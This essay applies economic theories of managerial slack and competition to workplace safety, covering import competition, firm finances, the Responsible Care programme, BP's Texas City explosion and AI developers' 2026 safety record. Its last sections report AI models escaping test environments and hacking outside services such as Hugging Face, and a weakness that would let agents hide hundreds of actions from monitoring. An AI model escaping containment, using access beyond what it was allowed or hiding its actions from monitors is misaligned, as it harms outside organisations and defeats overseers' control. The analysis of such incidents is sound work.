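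Islam, Loriot and Rahman (2025), in *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety*, also found that firms facing intense competition broke more safety rules and paid larger penalties. To test whether competition was the cause, they used cuts in import tariffs, which expose firms to foreign rivals for reasons largely unrelated to their safety records. Violations got significantly worse after the cuts. Pressure from stock market analysts strengthened the effect and unions weakened it, much as they did when owners' oversight changed.

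The Fox School of Business (2025) describes a study by Mao that followed American workplaces from 2002 to 2011. Chinese competition reduced firms' revenue and their investment in safety, and injuries rose. Heavy drinking also increased, especially among men, which suggests that some of the injuries came from workers' anxiety about their jobs. The harm was smaller at firms whose products were harder to replace with a rival's. Islam and colleagues likewise found that the results depended on whether a firm competed by cutting costs or by making its products different.

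### Safer industries with more dangerous factories

*Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (Lai, Lu and Ng, 2022) seems to show the opposite. It found lower injury rates in industries that faced more competition from the same Chinese imports. But it compared whole industries between 1992 and 2011, so its figures include the effect of factories closing and jobs disappearing, and imports removed dangerous jobs faster than safe ones.

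The average injury rate can therefore fall while the remaining dangerous work becomes more dangerous. Suppose an industry has 50 dangerous jobs, with 12 injuries a year per 100 workers, and 50 safe ones, with 4. The overall rate is 8. If imports eliminate half the dangerous jobs and the rate in the remaining dangerous jobs rises to 14, the overall rate falls to about 7.3. For this reason, Lai and colleagues say their results do not contradict the finding about small factories.

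Evidence on individual workplaces is more useful for studying how managers behave. When a dangerous factory closes, average safety can improve even if no manager has taken more care.

Injuries can also rise when business is good. *No Pain, No Gain* (2016) used records of Danish workers and their employers and found that growth in a firm's exports led people to work harder, which raised their incomes but also their risk of illness and injury. Such a firm is neither short of money nor about to close, so some of the harm under competition may come from the pace of work.

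### Was the extra safety a luxury?

Discretion theory offers another explanation for these injuries. In Williamson's model, a manager spends less on amenities she enjoys as profit nears the required minimum. If safety was one of these amenities, competition from imports would have forced her to give it up, and she would restore it once competition eased.

The rise in violations counts against this, as does the rise after the activist investors' campaigns. The risk of closure more easily explains the difference between small and large plants, since small plants are more likely to close. But managers of small plants may also know their workers better and care more about them. None of the studies measured what the managers wanted.

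### When money is the only thing that changes

Import competition takes money from firms as well as putting pressure on them. In *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2013) used injury records from 2002 to 2009 and found three events that changed a firm's cash without changing its competitors.

In 2004 the United States temporarily cut the tax on profits that companies brought home from foreign subsidiaries, which made cash more available to companies with profits abroad. Cohn and Wardlaw used changes in the oil price as a second test. When the price falls, a company that owns both oil wells and a chemical plant has less cash, although the oil price does not directly affect work at the chemical plant. Their third test used the financial crisis. Companies whose loans happened to fall due just after it began had trouble replacing them, while similar companies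 with later repayment dates did not.

Injuries fell when companies received more cash and rose when they lost it. In the tax and oil tests, the effect was mainly in companies with more debt, which could not easily borrow to make up a shortfall. Injury rates also rose after a company took on more debt. This is weaker evidence, because badly run companies may both lose money and hurt people.

Safety spending is easy to cut when money is short. A company has contracts with its lenders and suppliers, but usually none that says how often it must replace worn parts or hold a safety meeting. The benefits of safety spending are also hard to measure, so a plant manager has trouble defending it. After an explosion at a Texas City refinery killed 15 employees in 2005, investigators partly blamed repeated decisions not to replace a worn valve while managers were under pressure to cut costs.

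Lenders can cause the same problem deliberately. A loan agreement often requires the borrower to keep its debt or profit within certain limits, and breaking one gives the lender power to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after lenders gained this power. Lenders watch the company closely at such times, but they do so to get their money back.

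Cohn and Wardlaw cite two older studies of rarer and more serious accidents, which found that airlines with lower profit margins were more likely to have them. They also cite a small older study in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations, contrary to their own results. They give more weight to their own evidence because they had a larger sample, counted actual injuries and followed the same workplaces over time.

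A company that is short of money may put off repairs that would pay for themselves, then make them when it has extra cash. So the effect of cash on safety doesn't by itself show that managers enjoy spending on it. In the accepted version of their paper, Cohn and Wardlaw report that a company's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises. This fits the idea that the postponed spending would have been profitable, though injuries may also be a sign of other problems that investors dislike.

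### Why reactors and factories differed

The new owners of the reactors faced market prices, but they earned very large operating profits because their running costs were far below those of competing coal and gas plants. The reactor sales had increased the cost of an accident without leaving the owners short of money. Chinese imports affected small factories quite differently.

| Workplace | Revenue lost after an accident | Threat to survival | Regulator's power to stop production |
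|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor under cost-plus regulation | Little, because customers pay for replacement power | Low | Strong |
| Reactor selling at market prices | Large and immediate | Low in the years studied | Strong |
| Small factory facing Chinese imports | Usually small, with other costs spread over years | High | Weak, mostly fines |
| Large factory facing Chinese imports | Usually small, with other costs spread over years | Lower | Weak, mostly fines |

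A worker's sprained back seldom stops a production line, so the factory loses little revenue even if the worker is away for a month. A fault in a reactor can cost its operator millions of dollars even if it hurts nobody. An AI developer would be more like the reactor operator if a failed safety test took its main product off the market than if it could keep selling while it investigated.

Whether a firm expects to survive can matter more than any of this. Hausman warns that her results may not hold for a reactor about to close, because an owner with no future profits to protect might skip some repairs. McManus and Schaur's factories were in that position. Weaker competition would probably have made them safer by giving them more cash and letting them expect to stay open longer.

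The reactor evidence does not separate the effect of competition from the effect of how owners were paid. Independent owners lost money during a shutdown because they no longer recovered their costs from customers, and this would have been true even without competitors. If a monopoly could charge $90 per megawatt-hour and competing firms could charge only $60, an hour's shutdown at a two-reactor plant would cost the monopoly $180,000 in revenue, compared with $120,000 for a competing firm. A rich monopoly can therefore have strong reasons to avoid accidents that stop production. Whether its managers act on those reasons depends on its owners, and Giroud and Mueller's results suggest that managers protected from takeovers wasted more money where competition was weak.

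Nearly all these studies also follow firms as competition increases, so they do not show that a firm which cut safety work during a price war would restore it afterwards, particularly if its managers had never liked it. The closest evidence comes from the 2004 tax cut, after which injuries fell at companies that gained access to their foreign cash. But the improvement was concentrated among companies with a lot of debt, so the extra profit from losing a competitor would probably improve safety much less at a company that could already afford safety work.

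## Do public safety commitments lead to safer operation?

A strict policy can oblige a company to do safety engineering that its chief executive would otherwise skip, a possibility the private-burden model omits. Older industries provide some evidence on whether this happens. American chemical companies have made joint safety promises since the late 1980s, and economists have compared pollution and accidents at their plants with those at plants whose owners made no such promises.

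### How a policy can stay on paper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal policies because the people around them expect it. A company with the usual committees and procedures looks responsible to customers, lenders and officials. But following the procedures closely might disrupt its work, so it adopts them formally without changing what it does day to day, which sociologists call decoupling.

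Suppose a chemical company sets up a hazard committee after an accident at another firm. The committee meets every quarter, and the annual report describes its work. The plant manager still decides when to stop production for repairs, and he still bases that decision mainly on how many orders he has to fill. Nobody has lied, and the committee's members may believe they are making the plant safer.

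A sheltered manager who likes making commitments but finds engineering a burden would probably decouple policy from practice. But a manager who cared only about profit would do the same if customers rewarded the policy and could not see how the plant was run. A policy that isn't carried out is therefore weak evidence about the preferences of the manager who signed it.

### What the chemical companies promised

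In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless firms damaged the reputation of careful ones. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join.

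Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up these practices but did not specify the results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required ongoing reductions in waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company might meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote.

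The programme could have worked without penalties. The chief executive of a dirty company might feel embarrassed in front of other chief executives, and her engineers might learn better methods at the association's workshops. But King and Lenox also saw that a dirty company could use the programme as a smoke screen. It could join, look much like the clean companies, and point to its membership as evidence of good intentions if something went wrong.

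### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox tested these ideas with the reports of toxic emissions that American plants must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Some chemicals do far more harm than others, so they gave more weight to those that require an emergency response after a smaller spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

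Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox relied on companies that joined or left during the period, but few companies did. Their evidence that the programme failed to reduce members' pollution is stronger than their evidence that it increased it.

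The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Emissions fell faster after the programme began, but mainly among companies outside it. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have shifted campaigners' attention to companies that had not joined.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join. Those that expect trouble reducing their pollution may join to get help, and they might then do worse than non-members even if the help is useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem by using the characteristics of a company's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If the programme works, the Louisiana plant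 should become cleaner.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" uses data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to undoing more than three years of the average decline.

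The size of this effect is uncertain. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. Neither paper found that membership reduced pollution on average. The method also assumes that companies do not carry improvements from one plant to another. If Dow had developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, however, the programme would look better than it was, so such transfers would not easily explain the increase.

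### Accidents at the same companies

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years. It counts accidents that employers had to report because a worker had died or at least three had gone to hospital. In the raw figures from their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, and non-members had 1.12. But members also tended to be larger and to work in dirtier parts of the industry, so they might have had even more accidents without the programme.

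To estimate how many more, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used federal rules that forced some companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants. Those companies had to do much of what the pollution code required anyway, so joining cost them less and they joined more often. The rules did not require them to prevent explosions. The table gives the resulting estimates for members' plants.

| Accidents a year per 100 plants | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
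|---|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents involving leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

A fall of 2.99 accidents is a cut of 69 per cent. However, the first two rows cannot both be right, because the accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first and so cannot be more common. The estimates are based on only 304 accidents. The first two differences are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the difference in fatal accidents is not significant. Companies that release more hazardous air pollutants might also run more dangerous plants, although Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that cleaning a plant's air emissions is separate work from preventing accidents inside it.

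A simpler comparison, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, so this is a cut of a little under a third from the 2.25 they would otherwise have had. It would still have saved about $180 million a year.

### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

If both results are right, the companies kept their promise on accidents but not on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by the costs and financial benefits of each. Accidents raise a company's insurance and liability costs, whereas several of the pollutants were unregulated, so cutting them was not necessarily profitable. Cutting pollution also requires new equipment, while preventing accidents depends more on senior managers' attention, and workers have their own reasons to help.

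Under the quiet-life hypothesis, sheltered managers avoid efforts such as paying attention. Responsible Care made inattention to safety harder. Chief executives had to sign an annual safety report, and those from leading companies pressed the laggards at quarterly regional meetings. A chief executive who would rather not read about a faulty valve might do so if she had to discuss her record with her peers the following month. But chief executives also had to sign for pollution, and that did little to reduce it. Embarrassment seems to have prompted improvements that were cheap and probably profitable, but not those that required large investments for other people's benefit.

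The reduction in accidents may also have been temporary. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) used a similar method for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. Companies may have been most careful while they remembered Bhopal, or non-members may have caught up. By 2002 the law required non-members to do most of what members had promised. It covered 75 per cent of the programme's activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

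### Bringing in outside auditors

Critics of Responsible Care blamed its lack of independent checks. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 plants run by member companies and asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated its experiment in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

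From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from independent auditors and renew it every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after this change. Across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

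One reason may be that the auditors certified only that a company had a management system, meaning procedures for setting goals, checking progress and correcting mistakes. They did not set a limit on emissions, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if it had a proper procedure for reviewing its emissions. Such audits make it harder for a company to ignore its policy completely, but they leave it free to choose easy goals.

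The certificate was similar to ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that has a better record. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than other plants did. But those plants had sought certification, so their managers may already have wanted to improve. Members of Responsible Care had to accept certification or leave the association.

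The American Chemistry Council's own figures are more encouraging. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24 per cent fall since 2017 in Tier 1 process safety events, the most serious category of leaks, fires and similar failures. The figures cover only members, so companies outside the programme may have improved just as much.

### BP's safe refinery

A company can also work hard to keep a safety promise but concentrate on the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

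BP's public goal was to have no accidents and do no harm to people. The measure it watched most closely was the personal injury rate, which reflects mostly minor accidents, and the refinery's rate was very low. Process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the pipes and tanks, was much worse. The refinery had a history of dangerous leaks, and 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years.

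After the explosion, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries. It concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. Managers can reduce falls with better shoes, handrails and reminders, but these won't stop a tower from overflowing.

BP's managers acted on the part of their promise that they could count, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of unmeasured tasks would predict, so the case was not simply decoupling. The neglect does not look much like managers seeking a quiet life either. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides include the investigators' finding that the pressure to cut costs and keep up production came from BP's group executives. BP was very profitable at the time and could have afforded the repairs, but its senior executives controlled the money, and the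 people running the refinery had instructions to spend less.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP, but also criticised the regulator, OSHA. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, OSHA's focus on sites with high injury rates had reduced its attention to other hazards, and it had failed to enforce its process safety standard at plants like Texas City. The refinery's low injury rate reassured BP and probably also made an inspection less likely.

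### When companies keep their promises

American nuclear operators have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and price regulation shielded them from competition. Rees also thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mattered, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear executives who ignored the institute therefore risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment.

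King later drew a similar conclusion about industry programmes in general. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. They also have impartial checks, and forums where members can revise the rules.

Short and Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), asked which individual companies keep their commitments. They studied American industrial sites that came under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, or if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less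 likely to keep it.

Surveillance helped and threats did not, perhaps because a company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty has what it wanted as soon as it signs, whereas regular inspections keep giving it a reason to behave. Regulators also choose which sites to watch and threaten, so some of the difference may come from the sites themselves. In either case, the result for companies with poor compliance records is discouraging, because dirtier companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care.

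### Are weak promises better than none?

A safety promise can do harm if it leads outsiders to relax. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a chemical accident did less damage to other companies in the industry after Responsible Care began. If people thought the rest of the industry had become safer, the pollution results suggest they were at least partly wrong. The programme may also have been an attempt to avoid regulation, as one critic concluded from the association's confidential documents, but by 2002 the law had taken over most of the programme's activities.

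Barnett and King's finding also weakens the case for treating the programme as a managerial amenity. If the programme protected members from the consequences of each other's accidents, it was worth money to their owners. Their chief executives may well have enjoyed signing the principles, but they would have had a business reason to sign even if they hadn't enjoyed it.

The argument for weak promises is that other people can hold companies to them. The Public Interest Research Group could embarrass members only because they were supposed to make their policies public under the programme. A plant that had promised nothing could have refused to answer without breaking its word. A promise can also outlast the person who made it. A new chief executive who wants to drop a published policy has to do so publicly or risk being found out.

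Public commitments can also help engineers. An engineer who wants to stop production for a repair would otherwise have to convince her manager that the danger is serious, but if a published code requires the repair, the manager has to justify an exception. This only helps if the engineer feels safe raising the matter. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey of crews working for Transocean, an offshore drilling company, in the weeks before BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. About 46 per cent of respondents thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

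The private-burden model can include this use of commitments. The sheltered manager in the earlier example did 2.5 units of engineering, at a burden of 1 per unit. Suppose she has now published a testing policy, and every unit she skips brings her a burden of 0.5 in embarrassment and arguments with her engineers. Her net burden from doing the work falls to 0.5 per unit, and she does 3.33 units, as many as the manager under more pressure did without a policy. The policy improves her company's testing even if she published it only for the applause. This depends on somebody noticing each unit she skips. If outsiders can check only that the policy exists, and her engineers keep quiet, she can skip units without embarrassment or arguments, and she goes back to doing 2.5.

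## Which theory fits the record of AI developers?

AI companies have published safety promises for several years, and in 2026 outsiders could also see how some of them handled urgent, expensive safety work. The managers' tastes are hard to infer from this record without knowing how much pressure they were under. To an outsider, a chief executive who skips a test because she dreads arguing about it looks much like one who skips it because a rival is about to overtake her.

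### How sheltered are the developers?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. According to Epoch's count, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has passed to a new model 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks.

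The count probably exaggerates how quickly a leader can lose its customers. When a company's new model overtakes its old one, the company keeps its lead, and a business that has built its software around one company's model will not switch every seven weeks. The leaders also have few serious rivals. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Even so, the leaders are close. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, the blogger Zvi put OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index.

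Chief executives at these companies therefore have little protection from competitive pressure, but some have more protection from pressure by owners. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and private investors funded years of losses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic did not offer shares to the public until November 2026.

Competition among AI developers has stayed strong, so the record covers only managers with strong rivals and, at some companies, patient owners. It does not show what happens to safety work when competition weakens. Giroud and Mueller found that protection from takeovers did little harm in competitive industries. If the same is true of AI, even managers who dislike safety work have had little room to neglect it for their own comfort, and any neglect is at least as likely to result from the race between developers.

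### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level required. Anthropic would pause development and release if a model was approaching a new level and the protections were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

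Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was keeping what had worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent. It had issued three more versions by the end of May.

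Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Suppose three developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster next year, so the total risk is about 3 per cent. If one pauses, its risk falls to zero, but its customers and engineers may move to the other two. If that raises their risk to 1.6 per cent each, the total rises to about 3.2 per cent. If it raises their risk to only 1.2 per cent each, the total falls to about 2.4 per cent and the pause is worthwhile. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on how strongly rivals would react, which is very hard to measure.

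A company that cared only about profit would also have dropped the promise to pause. A pause loses more customers when rivals are a few weeks behind than when they are a year behind, and the lead changed hands far less often when Anthropic wrote the first version, about halfway through GPT-4's year as the leading model. Discretion theory makes the same prediction for a different reason. If Anthropic's leaders made the promise because they valued it themselves, competition had made it more expensive to keep, and Williamson's theory predicts that managers cut such spending when profit gets tight.

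The quiet-life hypothesis is harder to apply. The clause might have forced the chief executive to stop a launch over her colleagues' objections, so a manager who dislikes conflict had reason to remove it. But rewriting the company's best-known promise was bound to start a public argument, which she could have avoided by leaving the clause alone and hoping it would never apply.

According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This explanation does not settle which theory fits, because any of these managers could truthfully have given it.

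The change is some evidence that the promise was not empty from the start. A company that never meant to pause could have kept the clause and ignored it, since outsiders would have had trouble telling when a model had reached the relevant level. However, the law had created another reason to remove the clause. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once regulators can hold a company to its published policy, keeping a clause it does not intend to follow becomes a legal risk.

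Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that all AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. That goes too far, because a policy can affect engineering for years before anyone rewrites it. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when the company has the most reason to change the policy.

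### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) tried to measure how well AI companies had kept promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

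These scores mostly measure disclosure. The researchers relied on public information, so a company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would have scored badly. Two years after the first promises, the researchers were still highly uncertain about what companies had done to fulfil them. Many of the promises were vague, and the White House had set up no way to monitor them.

We would expect the large developers to do well on such a measure under either theory, because publishing requires little of them, brings credit to their chief executives and reassures their customers. Apple signed a year after the first companies and was not competing to build the most capable models, so its low score may be weak evidence of how its managers feel about safety.

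One older promise was specific enough for insiders to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the research team, that the team had received far less. OpenAI had by then disbanded it. A profit-seeking company might well have broken this promise to keep the computing power for products, and a manager who had mainly wanted the announcement would have broken it too.

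The best-known scores for AI developers' current conduct come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from new technologies. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for its AI Safety Index of July 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and no company got an A in any category, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Four companies, including xAI and the French developer Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain some low grades. Mistral said the framework didn't suit a company that lets users download and modify its models.

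WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the graders also found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by recently weakening or dropping the limits at which they had said they would stop development. A Korean newspaper report, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), adds that the institute expects such changes to push other companies to lower their standards too. Anthropic has the opposite worry, that if a careful company stops, careless ones will replace it.

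The leaders of four very different companies are unlikely to have changed their tastes at the same time, so a shared cause such as competition explains the retreat better. But the retreat doesn't show why they made the promises, because under competition profit-seeking managers would drop promises that were no longer profitable, and managers who enjoyed the promises would give up the expensive ones.

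Anthropic's new policy commits the company to publishing more documents but drops the clause that could have stopped a product. A chief executive who enjoyed making commitments and dreaded carrying out the hard ones would have chosen this combination, but so would one who had calculated that reports reassure customers and pauses annoy them. The policy change therefore doesn't help distinguish between these two explanations.

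The companies made further promises in September 2026, when six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Signing was easy and public, and no company had to do it alone, so we would expect it under any of the explanations. We will learn more from the accord once an auditor has found a problem that is expensive to fix. Meanwhile, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, used its first meeting in October to order a report on AI risks and to put an official in charge of setting up incident reporting.

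### Tests with a way out

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies had already published long safety policies.

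OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the repairs that followed the July incident, which suggest what had been missing. OpenAI began to require stronger isolation wherever a model's code runs. It added barriers so that a single breach would not open a route to the internet, removed shared services an intruder might exploit, and cut back permissions that had been left on. It had previously monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run and test in which models used tools.

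Most of this is routine safety engineering, which a manager who wanted a quiet life might well have neglected. But a manager who works eighty hours a week on launches would also neglect it if nobody rewarded her for isolation, like the contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example who gets a bonus for speed. A third manager might have thought about it carefully and wrongly decided that an escape was too unlikely to justify the delay.

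Some of the neglect may also have been ignorance. A test environment that contained last year's models can fail to contain this year's, and more than one company made such a mistake, which suggests that the whole industry had underestimated its models. Only the companies' internal records could show whether an engineer had asked for better isolation, and whether the manager who refused was thinking of a launch date or had not read the request.

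The incidents fit less well with the idea that safety engineering is itself an amenity for these leaders. OpenAI restored a more secure way to run code "fairly quickly" after the break-in and defined stricter requirements for its other research within weeks. It had the money and staff to do much of this earlier. Leaders who enjoyed this work for its own sake would probably have had more of it done before July.

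Outside evaluators found further problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

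If managers dislike looking for faults and arguing about them, we would expect more repairs once somebody else does the looking, and that is roughly what happened here. This supports the quiet-life hypothesis only modestly, because an attentive company that hadn't known about the weaknesses would also have fixed them when it learned of them.

By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A manager who wanted to avoid unpleasantness would have been tempted to send fewer notices. But such a manager might still have sent them all, because some of the organisations could have discovered the activity themselves, and hiding it would then have caused much worse trouble.

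### Stopping work

OpenAI also stopped or slowed its own work several times in 2026. These decisions are the hardest part of the record to interpret because they were both visible and costly.

| When | What OpenAI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Restarted its largest held-back run on 28 August |
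| August | Slowed GPT-6 Astra after early signs that it could attack well-protected systems | Released it on 3 September, with the strongest hacking abilities limited to a few testers |
| September | Paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| September | Cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

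Much of OpenAI's work continued during the first pause. *Path to Astra* explains that the company stopped "certain frontier training" and then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls, while its largest run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

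The delay may have been the bigger burden. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and it released the model 27 days later. If a model is likely to lead for only seven weeks, a delay of that length uses up more than half of the lead. OpenAI would have spent some of those days preparing the launch anyway, so safety work probably delayed the release by less than 27 days.

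A company interested only in profit might still have done more safety work after the Hugging Face break-in, because another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. In the private-burden model, managers of every kind do more safety engineering when its benefit rises, as it did after the incident. A leader who cares about safety, or about looking careful, would have had the same incentive and might also have enjoyed the praise.

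Stopping may even have involved less conflict than continuing. Before an accident, a chief executive who pauses training has to argue with colleagues and investors, but after one she would have to justify continuing to journalists, regulators and worried staff. A manager who avoids conflict could therefore neglect a risk for years and then pause quickly once an accident brings scrutiny.

The August slowdown is more interesting because OpenAI acted on preliminary tests of what Astra might be able to do, not in response to any known accident with the model. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, had already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Once Astra seemed likely to meet it, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also significantly strengthened protections against harmful hacking before the release.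 This is the clearest case in 2026 of a published commitment leading to more engineering.

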